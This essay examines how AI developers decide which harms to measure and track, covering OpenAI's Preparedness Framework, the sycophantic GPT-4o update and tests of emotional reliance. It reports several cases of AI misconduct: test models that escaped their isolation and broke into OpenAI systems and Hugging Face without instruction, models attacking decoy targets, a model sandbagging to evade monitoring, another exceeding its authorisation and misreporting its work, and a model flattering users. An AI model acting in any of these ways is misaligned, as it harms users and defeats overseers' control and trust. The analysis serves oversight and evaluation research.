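In September 2025 the same team interviewed ten people from commercial and non-profit developers about why they report some things and leave out others. The answers support several explanations, and the best one depends on the harm.

Environmental harms are the clearest case of an omission that difficulty of measurement doesn't explain. Developers published energy and emissions figures in 2022, and the methods for calculating them are still available. One interviewee said the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies reported nothing to avoid looking bad. Some computing providers will not disclose where their data centres are, which makes estimates less accurate, but the figures published in 2022 were also rough.

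One interviewee said that no evaluations for bias exist because bias depends so much on context. Another said that the company was playing the subject down because of the political climate. The first claim is hard to reconcile with BBQ, a bias test with 58,492 questions, unless the interviewee meant that existing tests are not good enough. That would be a fair complaint, but developers also use imperfect tests for biological weapons.

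Reuel and colleagues attribute the gaps on privacy and on data workers to a lack of reliable methods. This seems plausible for privacy but less so for data workers. Researchers have published over a hundred privacy measures, but most of these assess datasets and may not work well for a model trained on much of the internet.

 A developer may struggle to measure how moderators cope with disturbing material, but wages, hours and headcount are ordinary business records.

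Sensitive content, such as hate speech, gets the most consistent attention. Interviewees said that it is easier to define than the other subjects and that offensive output damages a company's reputation. Either reason could produce the same pattern of reporting, so the reports cannot show which matters more. A third interviewee's description of evaluation in general suggests that companies' interests matter more, since tests often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

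Rismani and colleagues note that convenience, precedent and available tools also often determine what people measure, which would help explain why so much bias testing relies on BBQ. Williams and Scurrell say internal testers are mostly adult technical professionals, who look for failures they can imagine. Some harms may therefore be missing because nobody on the team thought of them. For example, a security researcher may spot a manipulative prompt that a child would take for friendly conversation.

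Better evidence could separate these explanations:

- If difficulty is the obstacle, reporting should rise soon after somebody publishes a workable method. In the nuclear case it did not, since the planners turned down Brode's fire method in 1992.
- If cost is the obstacle, developers should adopt a free, ready-made test even when the results are likely to embarrass them.
- If commercial interest is the obstacle, internal records should contain results that the company chose not to publish, and a legal duty to report should produce figures quickly.
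- If fashion is the obstacle, academics with no product to protect should neglect the same harms as companies.

None of these studies makes such a comparison, and ten interviews are too few to settle the question. The counts also cannot show whether another team dealt with a missing harm, or whether counting it would have changed a decision to release a model. Finding out would require the history of particular decisions.

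### Ranking severity without a common unit

*AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that needs only a ranking of harms by severity, not a numerical value for each. People may agree that an injury is worse than a financial loss even if they cannot say how many times worse. The paper uses 816 expert annotations of incidents from AIAAIC, a public repository of AI incidents and controversies. Each annotation gives a category of harm and a group of people affected.

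The method works in three steps. The user ranks the affected groups from least to most severe. For each category of harm, the method then finds what share of the annotations falls on each group. Finally it plots rank against the cumulative share and takes the area under the curve as the score, between 0 and 1. With *M* groups, the area simplifies to

score = (average rank − ½) / *M*

The team's example ranks nine groups, from artists at the bottom to the general public at the top. Political and economic harm scores highest, at 0.85, or an average rank of about 8. Physical harm scores 0.73, and financial and business harm scores lowest, at 0.51, or an average rank of about 5.

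The formula depends on the distances between ranks as well as their order. Suppose there are three ranks. One harm always falls on the middle rank, and another falls half the time on the lowest and half the time on the highest. Both have an average rank of 2 and a score of 0.5. Treating them as equal assumes that the top and bottom ranks are equally far from the middle, which the order of the ranks cannot establish.

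A more serious problem is that this example ranks victims rather than injuries. A worker's death and a worker's bruise count the same, and harm to the general public outranks harm to vulnerable groups. Political harm comes first largely because it mostly falls on the groups that Vei and colleagues ranked highest. They describe their order as illustrative and invite users to supply another, but depending on the order, the scores for political harm and physical harm can each be anything from 0.13 to 0.86.

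In milder tests, swapping neighbouring groups up to five times barely changed the ranking of harms, and the top and bottom categories kept their places even after the team deleted 80 percent of the annotations at random. The method is stable when people disagree slightly about severity or when data are missing at random. It does not correct for strong disagreement or for a missing type of harm. For instance, the data the team received had no "Environment" group, so damage to the environment itself could not affect any score.

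The 2026 study by Giudici and colleagues ranks kinds of harm rather than victims. It uses the MIT tracker, which rates every incident from 0 to 5 on ten kinds of harm, with separate ratings for direct, indirect and inferred harm. On the original index, which uses direct harm, malicious content ranks first and environmental harm last. The study also introduces indices that combine all three ratings. These almost exactly reverse the order, putting environmental harm first and malicious content last.

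The reversal occurs because the new indices measure how unevenly incidents are spread across the severity levels, regardless of whether they cluster at the top or the bottom. Environmental harm scores 0.461 on one of them, close to the 0.462 that a category would score if all its incidents had the same rating. Its average on the original index shows that nearly all its incidents are rated 1, the lowest level above zero. Giudici and colleagues warn that a high value does not mean greater severity, but also suggest that it may help identify categories that deserve a closer look. A regulator who followed that suggestion would start with environmental harm, which scores high because the incident reports contain almost none of it.

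## OpenAI's rule that a tracked risk must be measurable

In the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, 2023), persuasion was one of the capabilities that could keep a model from release. OpenAI removed it in April 2025, in the same revision that introduced criteria for deciding which risks the framework tracks. One of those criteria is that a risk must be measurable, but OpenAI gave a different reason for removing persuasion.

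### The five criteria

OpenAI watches a capability most closely, as a "Tracked Category", if the risk it creates meets five criteria. OpenAI defines them roughly as follows:

1. Plausible: there is an identifiable path by which the most capable AI models could lead to a severe harm in that area.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capabilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm".
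3. Severe: at least one plausible threat model in the area ends in severe harm.
4. Net new: without such AI, using tools like those of 2021, nobody could bring about the same outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure could put it right.

Harm counts as severe if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI says it chose this high threshold so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its wider safety work covers many lesser harms.

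To meet the measurability criterion, OpenAI only needs a test of some model ability that rises and falls with the danger, such as skill at troubleshooting the laboratory work behind a biological weapon. It doesn't have to estimate how many people a model might kill, or how likely that is. Even a very precise test is no use, though, if the ability it measures has little to do with whether the harm happens.

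The definition of severe harm measures it only in casualties and money, so a harm that shows up in neither does not qualify, however large it is.

### What each category requires

The three tracked categories are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI tests for all of them before each major release and sends the results to its internal advisory group. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have sufficient safeguards before releasing it. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it opens an unprecedented route to severe harm. OpenAI then also needs safeguards during development, and it has promised to halt further development until it has specified those safeguards.

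Below these are five "Research Categories", which cover:

- working for long periods without human direction
- sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test
- autonomous replication, in which a model survives, copies itself and gathers resources
- undermining safeguards
- nuclear and radiological weapons

OpenAI commits to developing threat models for its research categories, improving the tests and publishing summaries "where feasible". Some of these categories also affect what OpenAI must do about a tracked risk. For example, if a model is High in any tracked category, OpenAI must report on its safeguards against the model acting on its own. But research categories have no High or Critical thresholds, so no finding in them automatically holds back a release.

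Measurability matters most at the boundary between tracked and research categories. OpenAI says that some research categories need more work before anyone can measure them rigorously, while others do no direct harm but could weaken its safeguards. Autonomous replication was part of a tracked category in 2023, but OpenAI later moved it to a research category because its threat models were "not yet sufficiently mature". That is fairly close to leaving out a harm because it is hard to measure. OpenAI did at least promise research, as American civil defence officials had done for fire. But it set no deadline for either tracking a research category or dropping it, and Brode's decade of work on fire shows how long research can continue without affecting a decision.

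The 2025 revision also changed the consequences of a rating. OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model above "medium" risk (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). It dropped the low and medium levels, saying they had played no operational part, and now allows itself to release a model rated High if it has sufficient safeguards. If a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable protections, OpenAI may relax its requirements, provided it says so publicly, does not meaningfully raise the overall risk and stays more protective than the competitor.

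### Which criterion persuasion failed

In its brief explanation for removing persuasion, OpenAI says that the framework is for risks that meet a specific definition of severe harm, and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". A footnote points to the figures for deaths and economic damage. OpenAI may have had other objections, since it wrote "criteria" in the plural, but severity is the only one it names. If measurement had been the obstacle, the company could have made persuasion a research category, as it did with autonomous replication, instead of removing it from the framework.

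It is less clear that persuasion fails on severity. Suppose that during an epidemic somebody uses chatbots to talk millions of people out of a vaccine, and several thousand of them die. This path is easy to describe, so persuasion seems to meet the plausibility criterion. It also seems to meet the severity criterion as OpenAI words it, since one such threat model is enough. OpenAI presumably thinks a model would add too little to make so many deaths plausible. It may be right, but its explanation includes no estimate that others could check.

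OpenAI defines severe harm in terms of casualties and economic damage. This more or less excludes election manipulation, which can change who wins without killing anyone or causing damage that an economist could price. The war planners similarly excluded fire damage by defining damage as the effect of pressure on a target. OpenAI may have chosen casualties and money because people can count them, or because it considers mass death and economic ruin the worst outcomes. Only the first reason would mean that election manipulation was left out because its harm is hard to quantify.

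Persuasion probably meets the "net new" criterion. Propaganda is old, but in 2021 nobody could cheaply hold a separate, responsive conversation with each of a million voters. Biological weapons qualify on similar grounds, since experts could already make them but AI could now help people with only basic training do so.

The last criterion is harder for persuasion to meet. Beliefs usually change gradually and can change back, although an election result is difficult to undo. The criterion is also hard to meet for diffuse harms, which are spread over many people or years with no single event to mark them. These harms are rarely instantaneous, so OpenAI would track them only if nobody could remedy them.

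### What persuasion experiments can measure

Whether persuasion is measurable depends on the purpose of the measurement. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 people in Britain, using 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model that argued for it, and rated their agreement again. The researchers compared their ratings with those of people whom no model had tried to persuade.

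Extra training aimed at persuasion made models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and prompting made them up to 27 percent more persuasive. Using a larger model or tailoring the argument to the person mattered less. Combining the most effective techniques moved opinions by about 16 points on average, and by about 26 points among people who were initially opposed. The researchers also checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims and found that the methods that increased persuasion reduced accuracy. A month later, roughly 40 percent of the effect on opinions remained.

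Researchers can therefore measure persuasive effect well enough to rank models and to find out what makes them more persuasive. The study appeared a few months after OpenAI's revision, so the company could not have relied on it. But OpenAI had done smaller tests of its own, and in 2024 it rated GPT-4o a medium risk for persuasion.

Linking a shift in opinion to a severe harm is much harder. In a hypothetical election, two parties are one percentage point apart. Each voter who switches sides changes the margin by two votes, so if a share *r* of voters talk with a persuasive model and a share *c* of those switch, the margin changes by 2*rc*.

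| Voters who talk with the model (*r*) | Share of them who switch (*c*) | Change in the margin |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 0.04 points |
| 10% | 2% | 0.4 points |
| 20% | 5% | 2 points |

Only the last case changes the result. Hackenburg's experiments provide only indirect evidence about *c*, because moving several points on a scale is different from changing one's vote. They provide no evidence about *r*, because the researchers recruited their participants, whereas a propagandist has to find people who are willing to talk. The calculation also ignores the other party, which may have a chatbot too. Even if the election result did change, someone would still have to connect that to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars.

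Tests for biological weapons don't measure deaths either, but they may track danger more closely than tests of persuasion do. If a would-be attacker mainly lacks expertise, a model that supplies it removes the main obstacle, so a test of the model's expertise tracks the danger fairly closely. A propagandist may already be persuasive but lack an audience, in which case a more persuasive model changes less. On this view, persuasion fails the measurability criterion even though researchers can measure persuasiveness very well.

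That argument is less convincing because OpenAI doesn't need a single test to cover both the ability and the audience. It already judges residual risk after deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, and it could consider the audience then. The threshold could be simpler, such as whether the model moves opinions further than a skilled human campaigner does.

OpenAI did not cite difficulty of measurement when it removed persuasion from its tracked risks. An AI safety researcher outside the company made that argument, telling Goldman and Kahn anonymously that persuasion is difficult to evaluate before release and more amorphous than help with weapons or cyberattacks. OpenAI has since moved closer to this position by taking an exploratory approach to manipulation in its May 2026 legal compliance framework.

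### Handling persuasion by other means

*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of the change, assigned persuasion to other policies. These include the Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave, and restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying. OpenAI also investigates misuse, including covert influence operations. In the framework, OpenAI argues that many problems of AI persuasion need society-wide solutions. It helps steer C2PA, a coalition that develops standards for recording the origin of digital content, and has supported state legislation on the subject in Florida and California.

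This is a reasonable way to deal with organised campaigns. An influence operation leaves traces across many accounts, which investigators can find but a test of the model before release could not. The anonymous researcher also thought terms of service were a sensible place to handle the problem. But monitoring and investigation begin after release. The 2023 framework allowed a model to be delayed for being too persuasive, and none of these policies does. Rules against campaigning also do little about a model that manipulates people without a campaigner asking it to, for example by flattering them. This tendency, called sycophancy, caused OpenAI trouble within two weeks of the revision.

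Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at the Brookings Institution and other research centres, told Goldman and Kahn that the decision ignored context, because persuasion could be "existentially dangerous" to children, to people who know little about AI, or under authoritarian governments. Her objection is to the definition of severe harm, since a chatbot that ruins one child's life falls far short of thousands of casualties. OpenAI could reply that it has other policies for such cases. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated media, wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. He offered no evidence, and the public record does not settle the question.

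Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology said it would be troubling if companies gave risks a lower priority just as their systems were getting closer to them. OpenAI had already rated GPT-4o medium for persuasion, which gives her concern some support. The ratings also suggest that removing persuasion did not change any release decision at the time, because a medium rating had never blocked a release. The removal could matter for later, more persuasive models, which OpenAI no longer has to rate on this risk.

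OpenAI therefore knew about the harm from persuasion and gave low severity as its reason for removing it from the tracked risks. It kept policies against the harm, but persuasion risk could no longer stop a release. Difficulty of measurement may have influenced the decision privately, but OpenAI's public explanation does not support calling this the same kind of omission as fire.

### Google's opposite choice

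Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its safety framework. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) say a model reaches the threshold if people could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, and this could reasonably result in "additional expected harm at severe scale". They connect this risk to Google's earlier research on how AI systems manipulate people.

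Both companies require severe harm, so their disagreement is not just about whether small harms should count. Google evidently thinks manipulation could cause severe harm. Flynn and colleagues also said that Google would keep investing in ways to "better understand and measure" the risk, so Google set a threshold before it considered the measurement finished, whereas OpenAI's criteria require an adequate test first.

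Google's threshold depends on an estimate of expected harm, which no persuasion experiment provides, so a finding that a model falls below the threshold may be less informative than it looks. But Google has to make a finding, which outsiders can then criticise. In April 2026 Google also added lower levels in some domains to spot less extreme risks sooner. OpenAI had removed its own lower levels the year before.

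### When doubt counts as danger

OpenAI treats uncertainty in the opposite way for the risks it does track. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, based on several days of internal tests and expert opinion. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High.

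Before it had proof, OpenAI tightened security around Astra, paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet the new requirements, and began to monitor every use in which the model could take actions. It also said it would bring in government agencies and outside safety organisations to test the model. OpenAI did not halt work on Astra completely. The 2025 framework required a complete halt only until OpenAI had specified safeguards for the Critical level. It left the company to write that standard later, so outsiders had little to check the new controls against.

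Further testing supported the decision. In expert-led assessments, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and used them to run commands on the host computer. On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI confirmed that the model was Critical. If the company had treated an unproven capability as absent, it would have spent those weeks developing the model under weaker controls.

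The framework similarly lets OpenAI use a cautious upper estimate of a model's ability instead of its test score if the model may be sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform without detection when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. A risk that OpenAI tracks today might therefore soon become hard to measure. Read literally, the measurability criterion would then disqualify that risk, but OpenAI's handling of Astra suggests that the company would assume the model had the capability.

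OpenAI counts doubt about a tracked capability against the model, but doubt about how to measure a risk can keep that risk from being tracked at all. The difference is partly justified. The doubt about Astra came from strong results on relevant tests, whereas a company that assumed the worst about every untested ability could not release anything. OpenAI also cannot sensibly say that a model may have crossed a threshold that doesn't exist. But that is a reason to write a rough threshold for persuasion, because without one a worrying result could have no consequence.

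### The July 2026 incident and the promised revision

The doubt about Astra came a few weeks after the July security incident at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes in general terms. Astra was not involved. OpenAI was testing other models' cyber abilities and had reduced their safeguards so the tests would show everything they could do. The models got around the controls that isolated them, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face.

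OpenAI was therefore measuring a tracked risk when the harm occurred. The company believes the safeguards then on its public products would have prevented the incident, but they were not fully in place during the test. Its framework concentrated on the decision to release a model and required much less during development for models below the Critical level. OpenAI had monitored the internal work it considered most dangerous, but not every training run and test in which a model could use tools.

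OpenAI had partly foreseen the danger. Its 2025 framework warned that a model able to bypass its isolation and monitoring, and to work for long periods without direction, could undermine the company's ability to control every other risk. The framework set thresholds for cyber capability but none for long-range autonomy, which it treated as a research category. An autonomy threshold might not have prevented the incident, since OpenAI's chief scientist said that the company had underestimated the model, and it might have made the same mistake when testing for autonomy.

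Less than two months after the incident, OpenAI published results from a test that measured the behaviour. It gave models very hard hacking tasks in a simulated setting and planted decoy targets in the surrounding security systems, to see whether they would attack those instead of doing the work. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, attacked the decoys in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. The test measures how a model tends to behave, while the framework's thresholds mostly concern its capabilities.

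On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the incident and the early results from Astra together called for a broader approach than the existing framework. The company had stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run. It estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitored. It promised to "evolve" the framework to cover safeguards during training as well as release, and to better reflect what future models can do.

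In April 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, but it did not do so. It released Astra on 3 September, sixteen days after promising the revision, and still rated it against the existing thresholds. On 18 November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which explains how it contains, tests and monitors models from research to release. The document covers much of what the revision was meant to cover, but OpenAI does not present it as a new version of the framework, and no third version appears to be public. The changes OpenAI announced in August concern monitoring, alignment and security, and do not alter the five criteria.

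It is also unclear who would propose a change to the criteria. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denies this and says that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, which are the three tracked categories, all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. If expertise and staff follow the list of tracked categories, as they followed blast in the Air Force, there will be fewer people inside the company to argue for putting a risk back on the list.

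## The GPT-4o update that passed its tests

Ten days after OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked risks, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made the chatbot flatter its users. The update had done well in most of the company's tests, and the employees who had doubts about it could not quantify them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the decision to launch in unusual detail, though it is the company's account of its own mistake and includes no internal documents.

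### From Thursday to Tuesday

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April 2025 and completed it on Friday. Staff monitored usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. As well as flattering users, the model was validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before every conversation, to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday it started moving everyone back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

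Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former federal technology officials, collects examples that users reported. ChatGPT praised a joke business idea. When a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, it replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth. These reports describe single conversations, so they show that the model could respond this way but not how often it did. OpenAI's first statement on the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put ChatGPT's weekly users at about 500 million, so even an uncommon fault could have affected many people.

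### Four kinds of check

The update was fairly routine. OpenAI had made five major changes to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in under a year, and it expected this one to be subtle. OpenAI put its models through four kinds of checks before a full release.

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of questions on maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
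| Expert testing | Long conversations with experienced staff, known inside the company as "vibe checks" | Some testers said the model "felt" slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | OpenAI mentions no failure |
| A/B tests | A small group of real users, whose ratings, preferences and usage staff compared with those for the old version | Users seemed to like it |

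OpenAI describes only the safety evaluations as "blocking", meaning that a bad result could stop a launch. These evaluations were poorly suited to catching sycophancy, because a flattering model can harm a user who has no bad intentions. The company also tested for deception and hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact), but it used those tests more to track progress than to stop launches.

OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while and the company's Model Spec told models not to flatter. Other researchers at the company were studying emotional reliance, but their work had not become part of the release process. Nobody had asked the expert testers to look for sycophancy, and some of them were more worried about a change in the model's tone and style.

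### Why the thumbs-up could not reveal the fault

OpenAI finishes training its models with reinforcement learning. The model answers a prompt, several reward signals score the answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover qualities such as accuracy, safety and whether people like the answer. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked useful alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

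An invented example shows how this can happen. An honest answer scores 1.0 on the main signal but 0.5 on thumbs ratings, because some people dislike it. A flattering answer scores 0.7 on the main signal and 0.9 on thumbs ratings. If thumbs ratings have weight *w* and the main signal has weight 1 − *w*, the honest answer's total score is 1 − 0.5*w* and the flattering one's is 0.7 + 0.2*w*.

| Weight on thumbs (*w*) | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
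|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.82 |

The flattering answer scores higher once *w* exceeds 3/7, or about 0.43. A team that raised this weight from 0.4 to 0.5 would start training its model to flatter, even though nobody had decided to reward flattery.

The A/B test could not catch this because it relied partly on the same buttons as the training. In the example, a model that gives only flattering answers scores 0.9 with test users and the honest one scores 0.5, so the test shows a large improvement. Training had pushed the model towards whatever earned a thumbs-up, and the company then took thumbs-up as evidence that the training had worked. A check can find this kind of fault only if it depends on something other than the signal that caused the fault.

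Averages also hide rare harms. OpenAI later estimated that 0.15 percent of weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. A hypothetical A/B test with 10,000 users would include about 15 of them. If all 15 switched from approval to disapproval, the overall approval rate would fall by 0.15 percentage points, and a slight rise among everyone else would cancel that out. The users most at risk from flattery may also be the least likely to press thumbs-down.

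The buttons also record how someone feels about an answer before they have acted on it. In its first statement, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help users who come to regret bad advice, but it would not obviously help those who grow dependent on the chatbot, since they may remain satisfied for a long time.

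### The testers' warning

The update had scored well, and OpenAI had to decide before the launch whether to hold it back "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". OpenAI launched it because the users who tried it liked it. A week later, the company called this "the wrong call" and said the testers had been picking up on something its other measurements missed.

This is easier to see now than it was in April. "Slightly off" is a vague complaint, and OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers had raised doubts about earlier updates that turned out to be fine. If they raised doubts every time, the warning carried little information.

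But the testers' warning could inform the launch decision without a measurement of sycophancy. Suppose that a short delay does 1 unit of harm, a bad launch does 10, and the delay is long enough to find the fault. If *p* is the chance of a serious fault, the expected harm from launching is 10*p*, so waiting is better whenever *p* is above one in ten. Several experienced people saying that a model feels wrong could plausibly raise *p* above that. A delay would probably have done little harm, because nobody urgently needed the change in personality.

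OpenAI could also have run a targeted test for sycophancy, using either of two public question sets that Georgetown Law lists. Researchers at Anthropic had already studied the problem in 2023. Difficulty of measurement therefore does not explain the lack of a test, and OpenAI never said that it did. The difficulty did matter in the launch decision, when the only evidence of the fault was impressions and the evidence against it was numerical. Someone had noticed the harm outside the numerical tests, but their view was not enough to stop the launch. Taking the harm into account would almost certainly have changed the decision, since OpenAI reversed the launch within days of seeing the same behaviour in public.

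The Georgetown brief points to broader causes. It notes that OpenAI had lost many of its safety researchers over the previous year, and that two weeks before the update the Financial Times had reported large cuts to testing time. These may have contributed, for example by leaving nobody free to write a sycophancy test. They do not explain the final decision well, because the testers had already found something and the company overruled them.

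### Whether OpenAI has kept its promise

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to block launches over problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality. It would do this on the basis of proxy measurements or qualitative signals, even when A/B results looked good and the behaviour was not "perfectly quantifiable". This goes further than the Preparedness Framework, which requires a tracked risk to be measurable.

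OpenAI soon had tests for sycophancy. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (7 August 2025) gives sycophancy scores for a fixed set of conversations, where lower is better. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers from the fast model were 69 percent less common among free users and 75 percent less common among paying users.

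OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward when it trained GPT-5. This is sensible, but it carries some of the same danger as using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If the scorer misses subtle flattery, training may remove only the obvious kind, and the model would then pass a test that uses a similar scorer. The Georgetown brief had already warned that harder-to-detect sycophancy might follow the obvious kind.

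It is harder to tell whether OpenAI now blocks launches because of qualitative signals. The most likely example is GPT-6.1 Astra, which the company shelved in September 2026, before its planned October release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less lazy than before but "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization", or in how it reported its work to users (quoted in Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*). *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model also failed to check back for further directions when it went beyond what users had asked.

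This is a change from April 2025, when deception was something OpenAI mostly just tracked. By September 2026 it had helped to stop a flagship release, and OpenAI had made an alignment evaluation a condition of using Astra inside the company. Jain's explanation also doesn't involve any of the three categories of catastrophic risk that the framework tracks.

However, the shelving does not show that OpenAI now lets testers' impressions override good scores. The company may well have had bad scores. The Wall Street Journal reported that internal testing had found more deception than in the previous model, and OpenAI had published alignment evaluations for Astra a few weeks earlier, including a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) attributes the decision to concerns that researchers voiced, which could have been based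 on scores, judgement or both. In April 2025, the scores were good and only the testers objected. Stopping a launch under those conditions would be much better evidence, but neither the company nor the press has said that they applied to GPT-6.1.

An earlier decision is closer in subject. In March 2026 OpenAI indefinitely postponed an erotic mode for ChatGPT after staff objected and advisers warned that it could become a "suicide coach", according to The Daily Perspective's *OpenAI shelves ChatGPT adult mode, pivoting away from consumer gambles* (2026). Nobody could have measured that harm, because the product did not exist yet. But the warnings may not have been decisive, because the company's age checks were also making too many errors and investors wanted it to focus on other business.

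### Emotional reliance

Emotional reliance on a chatbot is harmful when a person's attachment to it displaces their relationships or duties, or harms their wellbeing. Sycophancy probably makes this kind of reliance more likely. But sycophancy can be seen in a single answer, while reliance builds up slowly.

Before the April update, OpenAI had helped to measure loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use among ChatGPT users. In March 2025, researchers from the company and the MIT Media Lab reported a four-week randomised trial with 981 people, who agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice with personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

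Voice users initially seemed less lonely and dependent than text users, but this advantage shrank among heavy users, especially those with the neutral voice. People assigned personal conversations were slightly lonelier but less dependent than those assigned open-ended ones. Across all groups, people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. This last result is the most worrying and the hardest to interpret, because the researchers assigned the voice and the topic but not the amount of use. Heavy use may cause loneliness, or lonely people may talk to ChatGPT more.

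The trial shows that reliance can be measured, but developers cannot easily run a four-week study of nearly a thousand people before every routine update. In August 2025, OpenAI still called emotional dependency "particularly challenging to measure", partly because it seemed important but rare, and released GPT-5 without a standard test for it.

In October, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many people show signs of trouble. ProPakistani's *OpenAI Knew ChatGPT Was Dangerously Sycophantic* (2025) converts the smallest estimate into 560,000 people, which implies 800 million weekly users. The other two headcounts below use that total.

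| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, so the rows do not add up to a total. The estimates are also fragile, as OpenAI acknowledges. Suppose that 700 in every million users show signs of psychosis or mania, and that a detector finds 90 percent of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other users. It will flag 630 people correctly and 999 wrongly. If it wrongly flags one in two thousand instead, the total for the same users falls from 1,629 to about 1,130.

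Even perfect estimates would not measure how much harm ChatGPT does. Psychosis and suicidal thoughts were common long before chatbots, and OpenAI published no comparison with similar people who don't use one. Attachment to ChatGPT does come from using it, but the estimate doesn't include how many of those people are worse off for it. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbots, found that their effects on users' beliefs and mental health at this scale are largely unclear.

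In the same month, OpenAI added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard tests for new models. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the share of difficult conversations in which the model avoided forbidden answers. For emotional reliance, the August version of GPT-5 scored 0.507 and the October version 0.976. For mental health, the scores were 0.273 and 0.926. OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the August scores exaggerate how poorly that version did in ordinary use.

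Clinicians found a smaller improvement than the automated test did. In difficult conversations about emotional reliance, they found 42 percent fewer undesirable answers from the new model than from GPT-4o, while the automated test found about 95 percent fewer failures than in the August version. The baselines differ, so the exact gap means little. But OpenAI used the same written guides to teach the model and to track its performance, which could inflate the automated score. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

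All of these tests score what the model writes, whereas the MIT trial measured effects on people. A model could respond perfectly whenever a user declares attachment, and that user could still spend their evenings talking to it. OpenAI has continued to test for emotional reliance, which its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes among six areas tested for users under 18. The card reports an improvement over the previous model. OpenAI says a separate safeguard, which tracks warning signs over the course of a conversation, covers only self-harm and harm to others.

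### What the lawsuits allege

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, filed the best-known family suit that August. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him, and OpenAI denies that it caused his death. According to their filings, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 showed that its earlier testing for such behaviour had been inadequate. He died two weeks before the April update made GPT-4o more sycophantic, so the update cannot have played a part. The case concerns the earlier version, which is roughly the one OpenAI restored when it rolled the update back.

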